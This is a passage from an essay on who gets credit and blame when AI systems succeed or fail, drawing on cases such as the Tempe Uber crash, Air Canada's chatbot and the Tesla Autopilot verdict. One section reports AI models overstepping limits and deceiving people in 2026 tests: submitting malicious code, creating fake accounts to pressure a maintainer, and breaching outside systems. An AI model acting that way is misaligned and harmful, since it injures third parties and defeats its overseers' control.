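Danaher and Nyholm can accept most of this, since a job can lose both achievement and autonomy. But it shows that their thesis is strongest for skilled work such as diagnosis, where workers had a good deal of achievement to lose.

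Scripter is less reassuring in the later paper *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026), where he criticises the common reply that people who lose meaning at work can find it elsewhere. He argues that even if there are better activities outside work, this reply ignores how deeply the meaning people find in their work is embedded in their lives. A 55-year-old radiologist can't replace her profession with a hobby as easily as the reply might suggest.

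### AlphaFold and the Nobel Prize

If the engineers achieved AlphaGo's victory, people who forget them are denying them credit they deserve. But the people behind a successful AI system do sometimes get credit. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence.

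The Academy credited designers for a capability rather than for particular results. Hassabis and Jumper helped to build a system that reliably predicts protein shapes, which is what they had set out to do. They did not work out each shape themselves, just as AlphaGo's engineers did not choose its moves. The prize therefore supports the view that building the player is an achievement.

The Nobel Prize is weaker evidence that the public notices engineers in general. The 2021 *Nature* paper that described the system had 34 authors, and at most three people can share a Nobel Prize. The two authors who received it were the head of the company and the leader of the project. An award's rules also affect whether it goes to people at all. A Nobel committee has to choose people or, for the peace prize, organisations, while the Go association could honour a program.

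It therefore helps to separate four recipients of credit: the model, the company that owns it, the company's leaders and the engineers who did the work. Hassabis credited several of them at once after AlphaGo's first win. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Defeats Lee Sedol in First Game* (2016) reports that he announced the win on Twitter, added "We landed it on the moon" and said he was proud of the team. He didn't name its members in that message.

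### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

The mathematics of 2026 is a harder test of the idea that success hides designers, because the systems involved were not built for one task. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of code, or about 250,000 pages, according to *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026). Communities around the proof-checking language Lean certified it within a day (McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

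In a letter that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge wrote that he thought of combining two quite different ideas from a simplified problem and guided the work towards the right setting for them, but that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". In one of many such moments, the argument needed a chain of constructions called theta lifts for a sum of length *X*, and Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*. Alpöge expected that suggestion to make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

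He did much better on Danaher and Nyholm's variables than the student with her ChatGPT exam paper. The result is immensely valuable, and he drew on years of training to direct the search. But he did not come up with many of the steps that most impressed him. His understanding is also in question. He knew the strategy, but nobody has read the whole proof, and McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

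De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that this is a reason to withhold the word "proof", which they reserve for arguments that people can share and learn from. Their definition is too narrow, since the code establishes that the hypothesis is true whether or not anyone has understood it. But they are right that mathematicians want understanding as well as answers. Until mathematicians understand the output, it is less valuable than it could be, and whoever explains it will deserve credit. According to McBurnett, the mathematician Terence Tao had already argued that his profession should give less weight to being the first to solve a problem and more to digesting proofs.

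The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has not decided who should receive the money. Forshaw reports that its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), computer verification is not enough under those rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof and it must gain broad acceptance. In IT之家's *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (2026), Bridson says the money matters less than who gets the credit, because mathematicians want fair recognition for their work.

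Journalists and bloggers differ in whom their titles credit. Scott's (2026) headline, *Anthropic's Claude AI Credited With Cracking A 166-Year-Old Mathematical Prize Problem*, credits the model, while Slashdot's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims to Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) credits the user. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) credits AI in general, AIAIAI.FYI's headline credits the company, and Mowshowitz's title names Claude and Alpöge together. None of these titles mentions the people who trained Claude.

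A handful of headlines is a small sample, and a headline has no room for a long list of names. There is also a fairer reason to leave the engineers out. AlphaGo's makers set out to win at Go, and AlphaFold's to predict protein shapes, but Claude's makers built a general model that can write letters and computer programs as well as proofs. They may have wanted it to be good at mathematics, but hardly anyone expected this result. According to a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, forecasters a week earlier still put a proof at around 2035. On von Kriegstein's test, Claude's engineers have a weaker claim to the Riemann proof than AlphaGo's engineers have to its victory at Go. The more general a system is, the less its makers can claim any particular success as their own, though they still deserve credit for the system.

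When a model gets the credit, some people on the designer's side still benefit. Claude is a product, so when people praise it for a proof, they advertise Anthropic. Alpöge's generosity towards Claude may have been sincere, but it was also good for his employer. An engineer who spent two years improving the model's training gets much less from that praise unless colleagues or future employers know what she did. The claim that success hides designers is therefore plausible for most engineers, but not for companies or their leaders. In the experiment on AI-generated art, participants gave the technologist some credit, but the questions had named that person.

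OpenAI's results had already raised the question of credit. In September the company announced a solution to another of the Clay Institute's prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. De Toffoli and Duede report that this set off a heated dispute about how much human mathematicians and AI had each contributed. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize, according to IT之家. De Toffoli and Duede add that in October OpenAI released hundreds more AI solutions to open problems. McBurnett downloaded the proofs that came in Lean and checked that they were internally consistent, though he says he did not understand any of them. If someone finds a mistake in one of these solutions, OpenAI will be responsible for correcting it, whoever received the credit, because the model can't be held accountable.

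## Who is blamed when an autonomous system fails?

People argue over who should share the credit for a success such as the Riemann proof, but after a fatal accident everyone involved has a reason to blame somebody else. According to the designer–deployer thesis, the blame ends up with whoever put the system to use. Accidents and court cases are in one way a better test of this than vignettes, because the people in them have money, careers and sometimes their freedom at stake. They are a worse test in that victims sue those who can pay and prosecutors charge those they expect to convict, so a court case doesn't simply record who people think is to blame.

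### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the system. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which folds up in a collision and absorbs force that would otherwise reach the people inside. But a moral crumple zone protects the technology, and the people who designed and manage it, at the operator's expense.

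One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, and the tank they judged it by stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running. Yet within two weeks a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish observes that "human error" generally means the operator's error rather than the designer's.

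Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly manually. One of them pulled the nose up, stalling the plane. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The stall warning also stopped at the steepest angles and restarted whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus already knew that the sensors could freeze and had begun to replace them, but American news reports led with the pilots. Elish adds that, under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

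*Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015), an earlier study of autopilot and cruise control, found that attention stayed on human responsibility even as machines took over more of the work. In the title, the praise goes to the machine rather than its designers, which differs slightly from the designer–deployer thesis. In 1986, for example, a newspaper quoted an expert who said the new Airbus A320 would protect its passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

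Elish chose cases that illustrate her idea, so they can't show how common moral crumple zones are. She was also writing more about press coverage and public opinion than about legal liability. The operators in her cases made real mistakes, and she accepts that the Air France pilots had enough time and knowledge to recover. An operator is therefore a moral crumple zone only if they get more blame than their control over events justifies, and judging that also requires looking at what the designers and managers did.

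Elish offers the Therac-25 radiation machine as a counterexample. By the time newspapers reported the overdoses, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer, and the machine had given its operators false information about whether it had delivered a dose. She infers that operators are most likely to be blamed straight after a highly publicised accident, and when they could see that something was wrong. On that reasoning, the radiologist who missed the tumour is less likely to be blamed than a pilot, because the mistake came to light a year later and her screen showed no mark. However, her signature makes her easy to identify.

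### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had both designed and deployed the driving system. The user was Rafaela Vasquez, a "safety driver" whose job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reconstructs the seconds before the crash. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away, but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it not to brake in an emergency and relied on the driver to do so. According to Fortune (2019), this was meant to reduce erratic behaviour. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about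 a second before the car hit Herzberg.

Elish reports that Tempe's police chief told a journalist within days of the crash that Uber would probably not be at fault. In March 2019 a county prosecutor wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but did not explain why (Jones Day, 2019). Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that she'd had "one job and one job only", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer replied that Uber had made an accident only a matter of time by putting her in the car without a second employee.

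*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the case, asks whether anyone could reasonably expect Uber's safety driver to respond instantly, but she would have had more than a second if she had been watching the road. Uber's real demand was that she stay alert while the car drove itself and seldom needed her, which people are known to do badly. Authorities said she was streaming a television show, while her lawyers said she was reading a messaging program that Uber's employees used for work. If the lawyers were right, Uber deserves more of the blame for the distraction.

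Even so, Vasquez neglected an easy precaution that she was employed to take, so she meets Nyholm's condition for blame. The case looks like a moral crumple zone because of how Uber was treated. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and stopped testing in Arizona, but only Vasquez got a criminal record.

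The case also does not quite fit the designer–deployer thesis, because Uber both designed and deployed the system. The division was between the company and the individual who worked for it.

### A chatbot's promise and lawyers' citations

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the deployer took all the blame. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral when the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could claim a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow that, and the airline refused him the refund. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate, and awarded him $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

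Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*), and called the argument a "remarkable submission". Moffatt was a user in that he acted on the chatbot's output, but the tribunal did not expect him to check one page of the airline's website against another.

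It seems fair to blame Air Canada, which chose to let software answer its customers' questions and could have tested the answers. But whoever built the chatbot was not a party to the case, so the tribunal had no reason to ask whether they were partly at fault. The case was also a small claim, and the decision doesn't bind other courts.

Judges have repeatedly blamed another group of users, lawyers who file documents containing citations that a chatbot invented. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about such material, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026). An older copy listed 1,455. The figures count decisions rather than punished lawyers, and some of the people involved were representing themselves.

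The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a brief containing police testimony that ChatGPT had made up. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, a local lawyer, had received the document at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

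These lawyers are the closest real counterparts to Nyholm's careless user. They are not moral crumple zones, because lawyers have a duty to check that a case exists, and anyone with access to a legal database can do so in a few minutes. But we can't infer much about designers from the number of cases, because the rules a judge uses to discipline lawyers in her court don't apply to the company that made the chatbot.

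### Tesla, Volvo and the Benavides verdict

Carmakers have taken different positions on who is responsible for a crash. After the fatal crash of 2016, Tesla said that its customers are always in control. Elon Musk had likewise warned a year earlier, in remarks that Elish quotes, that the technology had not reached the point where "a driver can abdicate responsibility". Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said in October 2015 that his company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode.

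Tesla and Volvo disagreed less than it seems. Tesla was selling a system that required the driver's supervision, while Volvo was describing a mode, not yet on sale, that would not. Both positions make sense in light of Nyholm's questions about who supervises the car. The more important difference is in what a company decides to build, because a company that keeps the driver as a backup also has someone else to blame. Elish reports that Google gave up on cars that hand control back to a person in an emergency because it didn't think it could solve the handover problem.

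Sometimes the driver of another car is blamed. Google attributed nearly all the accidents its test cars had between 2015 and 2017 to human drivers. But a surprising number were rear-end collisions, and Elish suggests that Google's cars may have been driving in a way that people behind them didn't expect.

In 2025 a Miami jury found that the driver was not solely responsible for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV whose occupants were standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

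The jurors found Tesla 33% responsible. Compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and the appeal was pending as of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's (2026) latest entry on the case, from July.

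The victims' side argued that the car should have had features to block Autopilot on roads like that one, check by camera that the driver was paying attention, and brake for obstacles outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which several business groups filed in support of Tesla, replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that automatic braking for objects beside the road could make cars stop for no reason. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features.

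McGee's use of the accelerator is a good reply to the complaint about braking, but a weaker one to the other two. If the car had refused to run Autopilot on that road, or a camera had warned him to look up, he might not have kept searching for his phone. General Motors had been selling a system with both a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped motorways since 2017, so both features were possible, if unusual.

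The punitive damages matter most to the question of blame, because their purpose is to punish. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there was no basis for them because the jury had found the driver primarily responsible. That doesn't follow, since one person can do most to cause a crash while a company's smaller contribution still deserves punishment, as when a bar keeps serving a customer it knows is about to drive. Whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to deserve punishment is a separate question. Florida's attorney general, supported by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the whole verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about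 $128 million.

The verdict is evidence against the claim that only users and deployers are blamed for failures. The driver was plainly careless, and the jury still punished Tesla, the designer. But it also assigned the driver twice Tesla's share of responsibility, as one would expect if jurors judge each party by its own conduct.

### Suits against chatbot makers and insurers

When the user is also the victim, the obvious one to sue is the company that designed the system. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbot, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims, including some under product liability law. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided who was at fault.

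Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after he took his own life at 16. OpenAI answered that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. This resembles Tesla's position, but it is harder to defend when the user is a child in distress than when he is an inattentive adult driver. A designer who knows how vulnerable some users are has more reason to take precautions.

An insurer has also defended itself by pointing to people who work with its AI. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the families of patients who died after UnitedHealth refused to pay for care their physicians had approved. The families allege that the company relied on an algorithm, nH Predict, that it knew was wrong 90% of the time, and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm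 was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision.

The 90% figure needs caution because it comes from refusals overturned on appeal, and patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. Reviewers share the blame for bad refusals if they were free to disagree with the algorithm. But if the company pressed them to follow it, they could become the moral crumple zone, because the company's defence depends on the claim that they made the decisions.

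Killoran and Park think institutions should treat public anger at an AI system as a clue to what went wrong. For instance, complaints that nobody understood the system suggest that its designers explained it badly, while complaints that staff could not overrule it suggest that the deployer gave it too much authority. Killoran and Park match designers with product liability, deployers with negligence, and users with contributory negligence, which reduces the compensation a careless victim can recover. The match for users is too simple because McGee and Vasquez harmed other people, so the issue was what they owed, not how much compensation they should lose.

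### When AI developers are their own users

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

Here the designer and the deployer both answered for what happened. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Anthropic (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real and unrelated person. This suggests that the model had not simply mistaken the target for part of the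 exercise, which points towards the designer's responsibility, while the open internet connection points towards the deployer's. Each had controlled something that the other had not, and the maintainer could reasonably ask both for an explanation, even though nobody had a loss to compensate.

In two other incidents that summer, the designer was testing its own models, so there was no separate deployer to blame. OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the European Commission's AI Office had asked both companies for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office asked because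 it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. The companies could face fines of up to 3% of their yearly sales, but the EU's AI Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. The Commission could argue that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If that argument fails, the companies would avoid a fine under the Act but would still be to blame for any precautions they neglected.

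The cases compare as follows.

| Case | Designer | Deployer | User | Who answered for it | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe crash | Uber | Uber | Safety driver | Driver in a criminal court; Uber through a settlement | Driver's failure to watch the road |
| *Moffatt* | Not a party | Air Canada | Customer | Air Canada | Failure to ensure accurate answers |
| Invented citations | Chatbot makers | Lawyers or their firms | Lawyers | Lawyers | Failure to check |
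| *Benavides* | Tesla | The driver | The driver | Driver 67%, Tesla 33% | Distraction; defective design and warnings |
| Garcia's suit | Character Technologies | Character Technologies | Her son | Company and Google, through a settlement | Alleged defects in the product |
| UK test | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | The institute's testers | Both published accounts | Model's conduct and test conditions |
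| Summer 2026 breaches | OpenAI; Anthropic | The same companies | Their staff | Both face questions from the Commission | Possible failure to assess risks |

Users got most of the blame when they were adults with a clear duty, such as driving safely or checking a citation. Companies had to answer for the failure when the user was a customer or a child, or when they had run the system themselves. This pattern is more consistent with Meier and colleagues' finding that blame goes to whoever acted wrongly than with a rule that the deployer is always blamed. The type of case also matters. The criminal case in Tempe ended with an individual's conviction, while civil claims involved the companies, which have more money.

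### Provider and deployer duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act now explicitly divides responsibility between "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. In the scan-reading example, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The radiologist is neither, because she works under the hospital's authority.

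A scan reader would normally count as high-risk under the Act because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Its provider must manage its risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records and tell deployers how accurate it is and where it fails. The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. The hospital must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support.

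A hospital that allowed forty seconds per scan would struggle to show that it had given the radiologist the support she needed. The Act therefore makes it harder to turn her into a moral crumple zone, at least on paper. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. Developers of general-purpose models such as Claude already have separate duties, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. Fines under the Act go to public authorities, so they don't compensate patients.

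### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm caused by defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer is liable if the defect causes death, injury or certain other losses, and the victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates it controls, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

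Victims of opaque systems get some help with evidence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows. If the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume either or both, provided the victim shows they are likely. The manufacturer owes the victim the same amount even if somebody else's mistake contributed to the harm, although it may be able to recover part of the money from that person. So a company that sold a defective scan reader could not reduce the patient's compensation by arguing that the radiologist had signed off on the result.

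This shifts the burden towards designers, contrary to what the designer–deployer thesis predicts. Claims against a hospital still depend on national law and usually require proof of negligence. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make some of those claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

The patient could still receive no compensation. If the company had truthfully said that its system misses three tumours in a hundred, and it missed hers, a court might decide that the product was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect. If the tumour was also too faint for a careful radiologist to see, there would be no negligence either. Nobody would then be liable or to blame for the serious harm she suffered.

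### Liability without blame, and blame without liability

A company can be legally liable without being morally to blame, or the reverse. Volvo promised to pay for crashes without admitting that its engineers would be at fault in each one. Neither Uber's settlement nor the prosecutor's decision not to charge the company established whether it had done wrong. The NTSB's findings about Uber's safety culture are much better evidence on that point, although the board investigates accidents to prevent future ones and does not decide who is legally at fault.

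Employment further separates who is at fault from who pays. If the radiologist barely glanced at the scan, the hospital or its insurer would probably pay the patient, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. The radiologist might never pay anything, even though she should have looked at the scan properly.

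## How does the asymmetry affect designers' motivation and accountability?

Designers decide how carefully to build a system long before it fails, and the credit and blame they expect may affect how much care they take. Nyholm argues that people want credit and fear blame whether or not they deserve it. If so, a designer who expects little of either has less reason to be careful.

### A model of a designer's choice

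The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A designer working alone chooses how much care to take, *e*, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as possible). For simplicity, *e* is also the chance that her system succeeds. Care requires 50*e*² units of time and effort, so each extra bit of care requires more than the last. Success brings 50 units of credit, and failure brings 50 units of blame. She receives a share *c* of the credit and a share *b* of the blame.

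Her expected payoff is the credit she can expect, minus the blame she can expect, minus the cost of her care:

payoff = 50*ce* − 50*b*(1 − *e*) − 50*e*²

Extra care makes credit more likely and blame less likely, which benefits her at a rate of 50*c* + 50*b*. It costs her effort at a rate of 100*e*. She does best where the two rates are equal:

*e* = (50*c* + 50*b*)/100

| Share of credit (*c*) | Share of blame (*b*) | Care (*e*) | Payoff |
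|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −8 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | −32 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 8 |

According to the designer–deployer thesis, people overlook designers when a system succeeds and blame deployers when it fails. Designers would then get only a small share of the credit and the blame. In the model, a designer who gets a fifth of each takes only a fifth of the care she would take if she got all of both.

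If the designer gets a fifth of the credit but all of the blame, her care rises to 0.6. It would be the same with all of the credit and a fifth of the blame, because her care depends only on the sum of the two shares. But her payoff is −32 in the first case and 8 in the second, so if she could get 0 by turning the job down, she would refuse it in the first case and accept it in the second. Blame can therefore replace credit as a motive for care, but losing credit can still lead people to turn down the work.

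More blame could make the designer take full care again despite the missing credit. With *c* = 0.2, this would happen if *b* rose to 1.8, which means blaming her for nearly twice the loss from the failure. Her payoff would fall to −40, since she would do all the work for a fifth of the credit.

Heavy blame may also drive away the designers who feel it most and keep those who take little care. Suppose an employer pays every designer a wage of 20, and each gets a fifth of the credit. A designer who feels the full blame ends up with −12 and leaves. A colleague who feels only a fifth of it ends up with 12 and stays, but his level of care is only 0.2.

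In the model, people blame the designer for every failure, but on Nyholm's view she deserves blame only if she was careless. Suppose people blame her only if her care was below 0.6. With a fifth of the credit, she would still choose 0.6, but nobody would blame her for failures that happened despite reasonable care, so her payoff before wages would be −12 instead of −32. With the wage of 20, she would stay. Blaming only careless designers therefore produces the same care and drives fewer of them away.

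Besides wages, the model leaves out equity, professional pride and teamwork. An engineer who owns shares in her company gains from its success even if she gets no public credit, so equity can partly replace credit as a motive. Professional pride can make people careful even when they expect neither praise nor blame. Most engineers also work in teams, where one person's extra care may hardly change the chance of success, so a team member may take little care even if the team as a whole gets all the credit and blame.

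### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Blame can make up for missing credit only if it reaches the designers. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable for the harm computer systems do. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates them for machine learning.

One barrier is the problem of many hands, an idea that AIhub's essay attributes to the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. It made it hard to blame any single person for the Therac-25 overdoses. Different groups write different parts of a piece of software, each part may depend on other companies' programs, and the hardware can fail as well. Machine learning adds more hands, since one group may choose the training data, another the training method, and another which of several trained models to release. These groups often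 start from a model that a different company trained for general use. Coeckelbergh adds that there are "many things" as well as many hands, since a faulty sensor can give wrong data to software that works as its makers intended.

When many people contribute to a failure, some may be to blame even if it is hard to tell who. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Investigators pointed to design errors, human errors, organisational culture and a lack of training, and many of those involved could have acted differently. The encyclopedia also describes a problem of distance. Designers of an automated decision system decide in advance how it should make decisions, but they rarely see the people it affects, perhaps years later. This distance can weaken their sense of responsibility, which can affect their motivation even when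 investigators can trace every step.

Nissenbaum's next barrier is the idea that bugs are inevitable. She observed that people accept them as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". Better testing tools can make a supposedly inevitable bug count as negligence, but machine learning makes errors easier to excuse, because nobody expects a trained model to be right every time. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with a promised accuracy of 94%. Its developers can say they expected each mistake if it does as well as promised, and call the shortfall a bug if it does much worse.

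The company that makes the scan reader can offer the same excuse by citing the product's miss rate, but it still has to explain why it thought that rate was low enough to sell it.

The third barrier is using the computer as a scapegoat, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Randomness is also easy to blame. Cooper and colleagues cite research in which changing only the order of the training examples produced tumour detectors that performed surprisingly differently. People decide how many versions to train and which one to release, even though a developer might blame a missed tumour on chance.

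The fourth barrier, ownership without liability, is the most important for designers' incentives. Nissenbaum observed that software companies strengthened their property rights while avoiding liability, often through licences that customers accepted by opening a package. Customers now accept similar terms by clicking a button. Cooper and colleagues add that companies cite trade secrets to keep out independent auditors, and that makers of robots and self-driving cars, such as Tesla with its Autopilot, shift blame to the surroundings or the human user. They also describe how the industry persuaded the US Congress that legal constraints would stifle innovation.

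In the model, a company that owns a system but isn't liable for it has a large share of the credit (*c*) and a small share of the blame (*b*). If those shares are 1 and 0.2, the company takes moderate care and ends up better off. Its engineers may get little credit or blame, in which case they have less reason to be careful than the company does.

Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent a harm. It would compensate victims without anyone having to work out which of the many people involved was at fault, and it would give companies a reason to take extraordinary care. The EU's new product liability rules partly adopt this approach. But this liability falls on the company, so it changes an engineer's incentives only if her managers respond, for example by giving her more time for testing or by promoting people who find faults.

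Making a single party liable can also put the burden on someone who doesn't know the risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that the business using a system may be unaware of them because suppliers keep what they know confidential or don't realise they have created a risk, or because the risk appears only when several suppliers' components interact. The paper proposes keeping that business primarily responsible but having regulators consider each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The hospital with the scan reader could then be held responsible for its forty-second schedule, and the company for its choice of training scans.

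Researchers disagree somewhat about whether these barriers can be removed. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine kinds of condition under which AI accountability is impossible, including the spread of responsibility within and between organisations. Cooper and colleagues think that the barriers result from how people produce and sell software, and that engineers can address the technical problem of tracing harm through borrowed components. Their view is more convincing for the problem of many hands, because companies can record who changed what, and investigators reconstructed the Tempe crash to a tenth of a second.

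Cooper and colleagues also give an example of progress. When models treated some groups of people unfairly, many computer scientists blamed skewed training data and developed methods to correct for it, rather than calling the unfairness a bug or a fact about statistics. This made it harder for developers to dismiss unfairness as unavoidable.

### Where practitioners place responsibility

For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 people who build AI in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies. All of them considered ethics a critical part of their work, but they assigned much of the responsibility for it to others.

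The interviewees said that the law, their employers and their clients set the limits on their work. One relied on their company's ethical motto but couldn't remember what it stood for. They thought that once a product was finished, responsibility passed partly to its users, and even to the machine, since it might go on learning. One interviewee, who had worked for a technology provider, compared the job to that of a gun maker who supplies the army: "you just did your job and you made the tool".

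The practitioners still accepted some responsibility. Their clients told them what to build but seldom understood how to build it, so the practitioners had to make many technical choices themselves. One worried about having made trade-offs naively, without seeing what they meant for other people. Orr and Davis conclude that practitioners keep a constrained share of the responsibility.

An earlier industry study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), likewise found that developers left the main responsibility to users, even when they were committed to preventing harm. But one respondent, who worked on healthcare AI, felt directly responsible for the wellbeing of some users, and the study suggests that responsibility feels more personal when a system could physically harm someone. Developers of software that reads medical scans may therefore feel more responsible than developers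 of a chatbot that writes advertisements.

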